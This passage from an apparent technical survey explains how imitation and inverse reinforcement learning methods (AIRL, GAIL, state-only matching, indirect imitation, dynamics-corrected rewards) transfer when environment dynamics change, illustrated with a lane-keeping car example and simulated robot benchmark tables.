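The reward $g$ depends only on the current state, so it cannot encode the effects that actions had in the original environment. The function $h$ captures the shaping. After training, the learner discards $h$ and retrains in the new environment with $g$ as its reward.

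Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ the demonstrator's long-term value plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a given state has one possible result.
- All states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them.
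- The demonstrator fits the assumed model, and training finds the optimal $f$.

When episodes have a fixed length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best policy, so $g$ is as good as the true reward under any dynamics.

The proof starts from the assumption that $g$ contains some shaping. The shaping at state $s$ must be the same for every action, because $g$ can't depend on the action. All the states that $s$ can lead to must therefore have the same potential. If all states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere, and the shaping is a constant.

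A chessboard shows why linking matters. Suppose a piece must move one square up, down or sideways at every step. It alternates between white and black squares, so no square leads to both colours. A learned reward could then add a point on white squares and subtract one on black squares, because the two cancel over every pair of moves. If the new rules let the piece wait, it could stay on a white square and collect the extra point at every step. If the demonstrator had also been allowed to wait, all the squares would have been linked and the demonstrations would have ruled out this reward.

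### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it under new random dynamics was optimal. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, the policy trained on it did only slightly better than acting at random.

In the second test, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training it has to go left around a wall, and afterwards the wall moves so that the point has to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

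The third test used Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. Its demonstrator ran forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A frozen GAIL policy scored −58.8. AIRL with a state-only reward scored 130.3, while training on the true reward gave 315.5. The AIRL ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways.

The gap between AIRL and GAIL here is due to both the learned reward and extra practice, because the AIRL ant practised with its disabled legs and the GAIL ant did not. Comparing the learned rewards with each other is fairer, since all of those learners practised in the changed environment. GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method, scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with an action-dependent one, so practice with a poor reward was not enough to do well.

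*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a rerun of AIRL on both tasks:

| AIRL's reward | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the state only | −8.07 | 175.51 |
| Depends on state and action | −19.28 | 46.12 |

The state-only version again did better, although this time the action-dependent version made some progress with the ant. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that the particular change to the legs may have suited AIRL. AIRL has scored poorly on other modified ants.

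Some poor results may come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) compared an algorithm that learns only from fresh practice with one that also reuses old experience. They argue that reusing old experience makes learning the reward less stable but later training more efficient. Learning the reward from fresh practice and then training the new policy with reused experience worked best in three maze changes and two ant changes, and performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with reused experience transferred badly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

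### Rewards that depend on actions

Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance. On the unchanged HalfCheetah task, Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored 892, against 1,840 for the action-dependent version and 1,811 for the demonstrator. A state-only reward may also miss preferences about how a goal is reached, such as saving fuel, avoiding jerky movements or pressing gently.

The cautious driver in the lane example has a gain of 0.5 at $b = 1$. No state-only reward that is highest in the middle of the lane can explain this, because the car could get there in one step. The reward $-x^2 - 2u^2$, which also penalises sharp steering, does explain it if the driver cares about the total reward over a long drive. At $b = 1.5$, the best gain for this reward is about 0.43. A learner that had inferred $-x^2$ would use 0.67 and steer more sharply than the driver wants.

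But once rewards may depend on actions, shaping is possible again. The reward $-(u + 0.5x)^2$ also explains the cautious driver at $b = 1$, because it penalises any other correction. It would keep the gain at 0.5 when $b$ changes. A second set of demonstrations at $b = 1.5$ would rule out this reward, since the driver's gain there would be 0.43.

### Random dynamics

When an action can have several results, AIRL's $f$ scores it by the result that occurred. Suppose overtaking leads to a state worth 10 one time in ten and otherwise to a state worth 0. Its average value is 1, but each example the discriminator receives shows either 10 or 0. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, warn that ignoring these probabilities can make a learner seek risks. They train a model of the dynamics and replace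 $h(s')$ with its average over the predicted next states. In simulated movement tasks, this did better than existing methods when the dynamics were random and about as well when they were not.

Random dynamics also weaken the theorem. Fu and colleagues state one version without requiring deterministic dynamics, but linked states then don't guarantee that the reward can be recovered. If the next state is random and unaffected by the actions, every state can be linked to every other, but the demonstrator's behaviour provides no information about the reward.

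Zhang, Zhou and Zhou propose replacing the linking condition with a condition on the rank of a matrix, and show that the new condition holds with high probability in large random environments. The matrix contains the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy. Their condition has the same weakness, because it can hold even when the actions do nothing. Their experiments support AIRL better than their theorem does.

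### Demonstrations from more than one environment

When a reward depends on states and actions, even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy in one environment leaves the shaping undetermined. Knowing the demonstrator's policies in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics differ enough.

With a finite number of demonstrations, whether two environments are "different enough" to identify the reward is a matter of degree. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the demonstrator wants to be in the second. Actions have no effect in one environment and a very small effect in the other. This difference is enough in principle to identify the reward, but the demonstrator acts almost at random in both environments, so the exact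 opposite of the true reward explains the data nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on that opposite reward would keep leaving the state the demonstrator wants to be in.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments as an angle. The angle compares the shaping terms that each environment leaves undetermined. If a learned reward explains both demonstrators to within an error $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss in any new environment is at most

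$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $C$ depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. They also prove that a reward from a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones. In a grid world where wind pushed the agent off course, they collected demonstrations under a north wind and an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind. The constants in the bounds can be enormous, so the bounds are more useful for choosing environments than for predicting the loss.

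Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a much more pessimistic result by letting the reward depend on the next state as well. They prove that, under the standard models of the demonstrator, a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment isn't guaranteed to transfer if the dynamics change at all.

Suppose a manoeuvre on a dry road leaves the car on the road 99 per cent of the time and on the verge 1 per cent. Adding 1 to the reward for staying on the road and −99 to the reward for ending on the verge changes the expected reward by $0.99 - 0.99 = 0$, so it has no effect on what the driver does. If ice raises the chance of ending on the verge to 2 per cent, the same additions change the expected reward by $0.98 - 1.98 = -1$. Multiplying both additions by 1,000 would still change nothing on the dry road, but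 on ice the change would be −1,000.

The two results are compatible because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the rewards can be and don't let them depend on the next state. AIRL's state-only reward also rules out this kind of addition. In each case, transfer relies on an assumption about the reward that can't be confirmed from the demonstrations.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make such an assumption explicit by fixing the average reward that a chosen reference policy earns in each state. This picks out one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, but it will be the wrong one if the assumed averages are wrong. In the lane example, assuming that a car earns zero everywhere when it doesn't steer would contradict the true reward $-x^2$, which penalises the car for being off-centre.

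They then compare two ways of using the data. The usual way estimates the reward first and treats it as correct in the new environment, so a small error in the first step causes an error of similar size in the second. Their alternative solves both steps together, using data from both environments, and removes the main effect of this error. If the first error is 1 per cent, for example, the effect left over is on the order of 0.01 per cent, ignoring constants, although other sampling errors remain. Their tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

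### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

To infer what a driver wants, a learner has to assume something about how the driver's wishes lead to actions. Skalse and Abate examined which mistakes in this assumption are harmless. Under the two standard models of a noisy demonstrator, misjudging the demonstrator's randomness is harmless because it only rescales the reward. But even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a large error in the reward.

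Suppose a driver with the reward $-x^2$ is in a car with $b = 1.5$ and so uses a gain of $2/3$. If the learner's model has $b = 1$, these corrections appear to stop short of the middle, and the learner could infer the reward $-x^2 - 0.75u^2$, which wrongly penalises steering. AIRL doesn't need a formula for the dynamics because it practises, but it has to learn the reward in the demonstration environment or an accurate simulator of it. It therefore has to practise twice, first under the old dynamics and then under the new.

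Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny difference between the assumed and actual policy can cause a large error in the learned reward. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees still hold when the demonstrator is not quite optimal, with an extra error that depends on how far from optimal it is. A bad habit can still be misread as a preference. If we treat the flawed driver's gain of 1.5 at $b = 1$ as optimal, we infer a reward for steering.

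### Choosing where to demonstrate

If demonstrations from several environments help, those environments are worth choosing carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner request each demonstration under the dynamics expected to reveal most about what is still unknown. They prove that the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. An environment outside this set may add a fixed loss from parts of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal.

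They tested this on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, drawn from one or more of ten available environments. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. The ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree in the first column, while in the second some were much more alike than others.

| What the learner carried over | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
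|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments used in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One robust policy, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than the cloned policy, even though the learner could use it to train a new policy for every test. GAIL's reward did worst. This result contradicts the general claim that a reward transfers better than a policy, but not AIRL's state-only theorem, because these rewards could depend on actions. With several environments, the learned reward clearly outperformed the clone when the environments differed evenly, but when they differed unevenly, it did so only if the learner chose among them.

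In a second test, the learner chose from 100 small mazes with the same rewards but different walls. It did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it used the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

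## What should the agent match when it can practise in the new environment?

AIRL has to learn its reward in the old environment, which is often no longer available. A company may have kept the recordings from last year's car but not the car itself, so the learner can practise only under the new dynamics. GAIL would reward the learner for reproducing the demonstrator's state-action pairs, which may now be impossible. The main alternative is *state-only matching*, which ignores the demonstrator's actions and compares only the states that the learner and demonstrator visit.

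### The same path with different steering

The flawed driver in the lane example has a gain of $k = 1.5$ at $b = 1$, so each step multiplies the distance from the middle by $-0.5$. Now suppose that the learner practises in a car with $b = 1.5$. It can copy the driver's steering or the driver's path, but not both. Each cell gives the position in metres and then the steering:

| Step | Driver, $b = 1$ | Copying the steering, $b = 1.5$ | Copying the path, $b = 1.5$ |
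|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / −1.50 | 1.00 / −1.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 / 0.75 | −1.25 / 1.88 | −0.50 / 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 / −0.38 | 1.56 / −2.34 | 0.25 / −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.13 / 0.19 | −1.95 / 2.93 | −0.13 / 0.13 |

To stay on the driver's path, the learner needs $1 - 1.5k = -0.5$, which gives $k = 1$. It steers a third less than the driver did at every position.

State-only matching therefore removes the excess force but keeps the overshoot. A learner with the best gain for this car, $2/3$, would match the recordings less well because it would visit different positions from the driver. In general, a learner that reproduces the driver's path keeps the product $bk$ at its old value. With sluggish steering, $b = 0.5$, it would need a gain of 3, twice the driver's. With reversed controls, $b = -1$, it would learn to steer the other way.

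GAIL's discriminator would not reward any of this. The driver always steers by $-1.5$ times the position, while the learner that follows the path steers by $-1$ times the position, so an accurate enough discriminator can separate their pairs everywhere except in the exact middle of the lane. The learner that copies the steering matches the driver's first pair before it leaves the recorded positions. A discriminator that compared exact pairs would therefore score this learner higher, even though it ends up off the road. Real discriminators are less strict, but the new dynamics still rule out a perfect match.

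### Modified ants and swimmers

Liu and colleagues, whose 2019 paper described the slow robot in the maze, built a state-only method in four steps:

1. *Predict the next state.* From the recordings, a network learns which state the demonstrator would reach next. The network adds random noise during training, so that similar states get almost the same prediction. If the learner drifts slightly off the path, the predicted next state is still on it.
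2. *Find the action.* A second network learns from random practice in the new environment which action takes the learner from one state to another. This is an *inverse dynamics model*.
3. *Build a starting policy.* The two networks together suggest an action for each state. In the lane example, the first would predict a move from 1 m to −0.5 m, and the second, having practised at $b = 1.5$, would suggest one unit of steering rather than 1.5.
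4. *Practise with a discriminator.* The discriminator scores states only, and reinforcement learning increases the score. A penalty keeps the policy close to the suggested actions.

They tested the method on Ant and on Swimmer, a simulated chain of jointed segments. The demonstrations came from unmodified robots, and the learners controlled modified ones. The table also includes results for learners that controlled unmodified robots and had 50 demonstrations. The demonstrators scored about 6,191 on Ant and 333 on Swimmer.

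| Learner's robot | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | State alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, unmodified | 5,853 | 284 | −394 | 5,989 |
| Ant, front legs a quarter shorter | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Ant, twice the density | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Ant, a tenth of the density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
| Swimmer, unmodified | 331 | 247 | 340 | 336 |
| Swimmer, changed segment lengths | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
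| Swimmer, 2.5 times the density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Swimmer, a twentieth of the density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |

GAIL and AIRL scored very poorly on the modified ants, but neither had learned to control even the ordinary ant within the limit of one million practice steps. Ho and Ermon gave GAIL 25 million steps on HalfCheetah, and GAIL matched the demonstrator on Ant in the imitation library's benchmark. The scores on modified ants are therefore weak evidence of how a change in dynamics affects a GAIL learner that has had enough practice.

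Cloning is a more useful comparison for the ant because it did well on the unmodified robot. It lost most of its score on two of the modified ants, but it beat state alignment on the light one. The heavy ant's motors were also twice as strong, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of weight.

The swimmer is a better test of AIRL because AIRL had matched the demonstrator on the ordinary version of that robot. AIRL lost between a tenth and a sixth of its score on two modified swimmers. It lost most of its score on the light swimmer, where several runs also hit numerical errors in the simulator. State alignment did clearly better than AIRL only on the light swimmer.

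Much of the method's success on the heavy ant came from practice. In a separate test of its settings, the best starting policy scored 1,219, and practice raised this to 5,208. With an ordinary network in place of the noisy predictor, the score fell from 359 to −62 during practice, which helps little when the starting policy can't return to the path.

### Matching transitions

Matching states alone can leave out how the demonstrator moved between them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the demonstrator repeats a cycle of movements 100 times while the learner completes only 10 in the same period. Both spend about the same share of time in each position, so a discriminator that receives single states can't distinguish them unless the state includes speed. In their experiments on an unmodified HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the learner did worse with the state discriminator alone than with the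 penalty alone or the full method.

A common remedy is to give the discriminator *transitions*, which are pairs of consecutive states. This method, generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), still doesn't use the demonstrator's actions, but a learner that moves too slowly now produces transitions that don't appear in the recordings.

Transitions are also harder to reproduce under new dynamics. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, tested this with a single demonstration of 1,000 states. They halved the gravity, doubled the robot's density or tripled the friction in its joints. These tests are fairer to the standard methods than the ant experiments because state-only GAIL learned the unchanged tasks reasonably well, whether it matched single states or transitions.

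On HalfCheetah, doubling the robot's density reduced the score for matching single states from 5,974 to 923, and for matching transitions from 5,082 to −234. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, tripling the friction reduced the two scores from about 2,100 to 810 and 876. But matching transitions scored slightly higher on the dense ant (3,667) than on the ordinary one (3,452). The original GAIL and AIRL, which also received the demonstrator's actions, generally did worse than Gangwani and Peng's proposed method.

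### Imitating the learner's own best attempts

That method is *indirect imitation*. The learner doesn't compare itself directly with the demonstrator, whose behaviour may be impossible under the new dynamics. It imitates those of its own past episodes that came closest to the recordings. Training repeats these steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy in the new environment.
2. A network called a critic scores each episode by how much its states resemble the demonstrator's.
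3. A small store keeps the five episodes with the highest scores so far. A new episode replaces the worst of them if it scores higher.
4. An AIRL discriminator compares the learner's current behaviour with the stored episodes, and reinforcement learning makes the two more alike.

The discriminator in step 4 can safely take actions as input again, because the stored actions are the learner's own and produced the stored states in the new environment. In the lane example, the learner might return from 1 m to about −0.5 m by steering one unit. The store would keep that episode, and the discriminator would then reward steering by one unit rather than 1.5.

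Gangwani and Peng justify the substitution with an inequality. Let $f$ be the function that AIRL's discriminator learns, $\rho^*$ the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $\tilde\rho$ that of the stored episodes. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two pairs of state and action, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[f] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[f] - L\,W_1(\rho^*, \tilde\rho)$$

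$W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the pairs in one set must move to match the other set. Fitting $f$ to the stored episodes therefore also gives it a high average on the demonstrator's pairs, if the stored pairs are close to the demonstrator's. In practice the method measures this distance between states only, because it has no demonstrated actions.

The scores for half the normal gravity were:

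| Method and environment | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching transitions, unchanged | 5,082 | 3,122 | 2,121 | 3,452 |
| Matching transitions, half gravity | 1,518 | 2,995 | 1,683 | 594 |
| Indirect imitation, unchanged | 5,240 | 4,107 | 2,751 | 3,320 |
| Indirect imitation, half gravity | 4,155 | 3,547 | 2,566 | 1,617 |

In half gravity, indirect imitation scored higher than transition matching on every robot. Its score also fell less from the change on every robot except Walker2d, though it still fell by half on the ant. It reached 3,975 on the dense HalfCheetah and 2,084 on the high-friction Hopper. The number of stored episodes mattered little. On HalfCheetah, storing one worked well, and storing 50 did little harm. The store can contain only episodes the learner has already produced, so the method depends on practice producing some that resemble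 the recordings.

### When the demonstrated steps are out of reach

Suppose the sluggish car, with $b = 0.5$, can steer by at most 2 units, so it can move at most 1 m sideways in a step. The flawed driver's recording contains a move from 1 m to −0.5 m, which no action in this car can reproduce. The closest the learner can get is the middle of the lane.

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) gives the example of a grid on which the demonstrator moves diagonally and the learner can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every square that the demonstrator visited by passing through a few others. But it can't reproduce any of the demonstrator's transitions, so a discriminator that compares transitions can become perfectly accurate and give no useful reward.

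Their solution is a substitute demonstrator called the *advisor*, which works under the new dynamics. To score transitions, a network trains on the recordings to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are accurate near the recorded transitions and get worse further away, so a larger error means a more unusual transition. For each state in the recordings, the advisor then learns an action that produces a transition with a low error. On the grid, it would pick a horizontal or vertical move that ends next to the demonstrator's next square.

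The learner uses adversarial imitation to match the recorded states paired with the advisor's actions. It needs this further practice because the advisor looks only one step ahead and learns what to do only in the demonstrator's states. The advisor is much like a clone with corrected actions, and like a clone it performs poorly in unfamiliar states. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the advisor scored between 0.07 and 0.27 when it controlled the robot directly, while the learner scored between 0.50 and 0.82. A score of 1 is the demonstrator's return in the old environment.

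Gangwani and colleagues tested each of five robots with double the mass, with half the gravity and with double the joint friction, making 15 altered environments. The table includes a method that infers the demonstrator's actions with an inverse dynamics model and then clones them. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with the true reward, a rough guide to what was achievable.

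| Change | Cloning inferred actions | Matching states | Matching transitions | Indirect imitation | Advisor method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, double mass | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Walker2d, double mass | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d, half gravity | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Ant, double mass | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
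| Ant, half gravity | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Humanoid, double friction | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Average of all 15 changes | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Replacing the demonstrator's actions with suitable ones was not enough. Cloning the inferred actions failed in nearly every case, partly because its errors compounded. All four methods that practised with a discriminator did much better on average.

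The differences among those four are smaller and less consistent. The advisor method had the best average, but plain transition matching won three of the 15 comparisons, and the ranking changed with the robot and the type of change. None of the four scored above 0.13 on the ant in half gravity or above 0.07 on the humanoid with double mass. Reinforcement learning with the true reward reached 0.75 and 0.48 in these cases. The robots could therefore do the tasks, but the learners that matched the demonstrator didn't find a good way to do them within the available practice.

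### Correcting the discriminator for the change

Another approach keeps the demonstrator's actions but adjusts the reward wherever the two environments respond differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, add a correction to AIRL's reward:

$$\eta\,\left[\log P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a) - \log P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a turn ends on the verge 2 per cent of the time on a dry road and 10 per cent on ice. With $\eta = 1$, ending on the verge changes the reward by $\log(0.02/0.10) = -1.61$, and staying on the road changes it by $\log(0.98/0.90) = 0.09$. The change averages about −0.08 on ice. An action that has the same effects in both environments gets no correction. The correction therefore favours actions that still work as they did for the demonstrator.

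The learner has no access to either set of probabilities, so the method estimates their ratio with two classifiers trained to distinguish the old recordings from the new practice. One receives the state, the action and the next state, and the other receives only the state and the action. If the driver made this turn more often than the learner does, both classifiers give higher odds that an example of it is old. Subtracting one log-odds from the other cancels this effect and leaves the difference in how the environments respond.

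In the lane example, the correction discourages steering. If each step also adds a small random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to the car's position, steering by $u$ units incurs an average penalty of $\eta u^2/(8\sigma^2)$ when $b$ rises from 1 to 1.5. This helps because the more responsive car needs gentler steering. But the penalty is the same when $b$ falls to 0.5 and the car needs more steering than before, because the correction measures how much an action's effect has changed, not whether the learner should use more or less of that action.

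The method also assumes that any transition possible in the new environment was possible in the old one. Otherwise, the logarithm can be infinite. Deterministic simulators can break this assumption, and in practice the method caps the correction. The paper's guarantee covers only how closely the policy would match the demonstrator if it ran in the *old* environment, not how well it performs in the new one.

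The experiments used 40 demonstrations from an ant with adjusted motors. When the learners practised on the same ant, every method learned the task, including cloning, AIRL and transition matching. The other methods fell further behind the corrected method as the researchers crippled first one leg and then two. This is better evidence than the 2019 ant results that a change in dynamics harms standard methods. The comparison is not quite even, because the published curves cover two million steps of practice for the unchanged ant and one million for the crippled ants.

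The corrected method also did best on five other changes, including a humanoid with a broken abdominal joint and a four-legged robot on a slippery floor. In another, HalfCheetah earned reward for running in either direction, but an obstacle blocked the way backwards. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with the true reward tended to run backwards and get stuck. The imitation learner, which had demonstrations of running forwards, scored higher.

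To choose $\eta$ without knowing the task's reward, the researchers train the learner with several values and keep the one whose transitions are closest to the demonstrator's. On an ant with one crippled leg, values that brought the transitions closer also gave higher returns.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, apply a related correction when practice in the new environment is scarce. Their learner takes about one step there for every 100 in the old environment. It has no outside demonstrator, but it does receive the task's true reward in the old environment. Training has two stages:

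1. Reinforcement learning in the old environment uses the true reward plus a correction that discourages transitions unlikely in the new one. The resulting policy behaves, in the old environment, much as a good policy would behave in the new one.
2. A second policy learns to reproduce the first policy's transitions under the new dynamics. Most of its practice still comes from the old environment, so the discriminator gives more weight to transitions that would be more common in the new one. The policy's reward combines the discriminator's score with the true reward.

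Raising gravity by half gave these returns:

| Policy | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, old environment | 4,897 | 2,170 | 4,130 |
| First policy, new environment | 653 | 1,587 | 257 |
| Second policy, discriminator only | 2,666 | 990 | 525 |
| Second policy, with the true reward | 4,093 | 3,472 | 4,409 |

The first policy's actions transferred badly even though its path suited the new environment. Imitating its transitions recovered a good part of the lost performance on HalfCheetah and a little on Walker2d, but made the ant perform worse. The strong results in the last row depend on the true reward, so Guo and colleagues provide only limited support for using a corrected discriminator alone.

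### How much can a mismatch cost?

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, derived a bound on the loss from using demonstrations recorded under different dynamics. They measure the distance between two environments by the action whose results differ most:

$$d = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left|P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a) - P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

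This distance runs from 0 to 2. They then compare two learners that practise in the new environment. One has demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator in that same environment, and the other has them from an optimal demonstrator in the old one. Both match the demonstrator's share of time in each state and otherwise act as randomly as possible. If the true reward depends only on the state and its size never exceeds $R_{\max}$, their returns differ by at most

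$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d$$

The result is for inverse reinforcement learning that matches states exactly, and doesn't directly cover GAIL or the methods above.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the largest possible loss is 200. If ice raises the chance of ending on the verge from 1 to 2 per cent, $d$ is 0.02 and the bound is 198, which guarantees almost nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, $d$ would have to be about 0.001, so the probability of any result of any action could change by at most about 0.05 percentage points. The distance also does not depend on how far apart the results are. In the lane example, even a tiny change in $b$ moves the car to a slightly different position, which raises $d$ to its maximum of 2.

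An example from the same paper shows how a learner can lose return even when it matches the demonstrator's states perfectly. On a road with a bend, ice sends 5 per cent of cars into a ditch, however well they are driven. The reward is 1 for every later step on the road and −1 for every later step in the ditch. The learner practises on the same road without ice, where careful driving always succeeds. After the bend, the demonstrator spent 5 per cent of its time in the ditch, so to match those states, the learner has to drive into the ditch on purpose in 5 per cent of its episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this reduces its return from 99 to 89.1.

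State-only matching can therefore copy the demonstrator's bad luck as well as their habits. The loss in this example is $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, which is proportional to the mismatch but only one hundredth of the bound.

Viano and colleagues propose practising with an opponent that takes control a set share of the time and chooses the worst available action. On the road without ice, an opponent that takes control 5 per cent of the time would drive the car into the ditch as often as the ice did. The learner can then match the demonstrator's states while always driving carefully itself, and the loss disappears once the opponent is removed.

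Choosing how often the opponent should act is difficult because the size of the change in dynamics is unknown. In simulated grid worlds, the standard learner did worse as the mismatch grew, while the learner trained against an opponent stayed close to the best possible return. Its performance fell much as the standard learner's did when the opponent acted too rarely, and was slightly worse than necessary when the opponent acted too often, because the learner became overcautious. The general guarantee for this method is also weaker than the one for standard matching, since it adds a term that grows with the opponent's share of control.

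## What can be done when the agent cannot practise in the new environment first?

An agent that practises on ice can discover that its steering overshoots before anyone depends on it. Many agents cannot practise in the real environment first, because doing so is too dangerous or because nobody knows in advance what will change. Designers can still train the policy for a range of possible dynamics, or give it a way to detect trouble and stop. Some of these methods use recordings from the deployment environment, but none trains the policy there before it goes into use.

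### How frozen policies fail

A frozen GAIL policy has usually practised under only one set of dynamics, and the one on the disabled ant scored below zero.

How much change a frozen policy can tolerate depends on the robot. Chae and colleagues trained one GAIL policy at half the normal gravity and another at one and a half times normal, then tested both at gravities from 10 to 230 per cent of normal. On the four-legged Ant, the policies tolerated the change fairly well. On the one-legged Hopper, each policy worked only in a very narrow range around the gravity it had trained in.

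Adding demonstrations from more environments did not fix this. In another test, the learner had demonstrations recorded at 50, 100 and 150 per cent of the normal value, but practised only at 100 per cent. It coped with changes better than ordinary GAIL did, but still failed when the dynamics moved away from those it had practised in.

### Drivers among copies of themselves

A car's environment includes the other drivers, so the environment's dynamics can change even if the road and the car stay the same. In the highway experiments by Kuefler and colleagues, GAIL learned to control one car while most of the others replayed their recorded movements. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) argues that a policy trained this way fails when it controls many cars at once. Each car now has neighbours that drive slightly differently from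 the recorded humans. If one brakes too hard, the car behind has to respond to a situation that didn't occur in training, and its error then affects the next car.

The researchers' solution was to let the same policy control many cars during training. Each car acts on its own observations, one discriminator scores them all, and the experience of every car updates the shared policy. This makes practice harder, because each update changes how all the neighbouring cars behave. So the researchers added cars gradually, ten more every 200 rounds for the first 1,000 rounds. They finished with 200 rounds of 100 cars, in episodes of 20 seconds.

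Policies trained this way drove more like the recorded humans than single-car GAIL policies did, and they collided and left the road less often. The method assumes that all drivers want the same things and can perform the same actions, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call an idealisation. It also prepares a car for traffic made up of its own copies, so a different mixture of drivers would be another change of environment.

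### Practising in several environments

If designers know roughly how the dynamics may vary, the learner can practise in several environments that span the range. Pooling the recordings from those environments is not enough, as the lane example shows. Suppose one good driver demonstrates in a sluggish car with $b = 0.5$ and another in a responsive car with $b = 1.5$. Each returns to the middle in one step, which takes a gain of 2 in the first car and about 0.67 in the second. With equal data from both, a clone learns the average gain of 1.33. In the responsive car, this gain multiplies the car's offset from the middle by $-1$ at each step, so the car swings from side to side forever.

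A gain of 1 would be a better compromise, because it halves the distance from the middle at each step in both cars and works perfectly at $b = 1$. A learner is more likely to find such a compromise if it can try its policy in both cars and see the results.

Chae and colleagues' method for agents that cannot practise in the new environment needs a separate demonstrator for each practice environment. It uses one discriminator for every pairing of environment and demonstrator, so three environments require nine. Each discriminator compares the learner's behaviour in its environment with its demonstrator's behaviour. At every step, the learner receives the lowest reward given by the discriminators for its current environment, so it can't earn a high reward by resembling only one demonstrator.

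They trained on two environments, at 50 and 150 per cent of normal gravity, and tested the frozen policies at 21 gravities from one end of this range to the other. Each cell gives the average return and then the lowest:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning on pooled recordings | 1,130 / 649 | 971 / 313 | 1,300 / −18 | 2,334 / 1,989 |
| GAIL with one discriminator | 1,798 / 959 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 3,614 / 2,857 |
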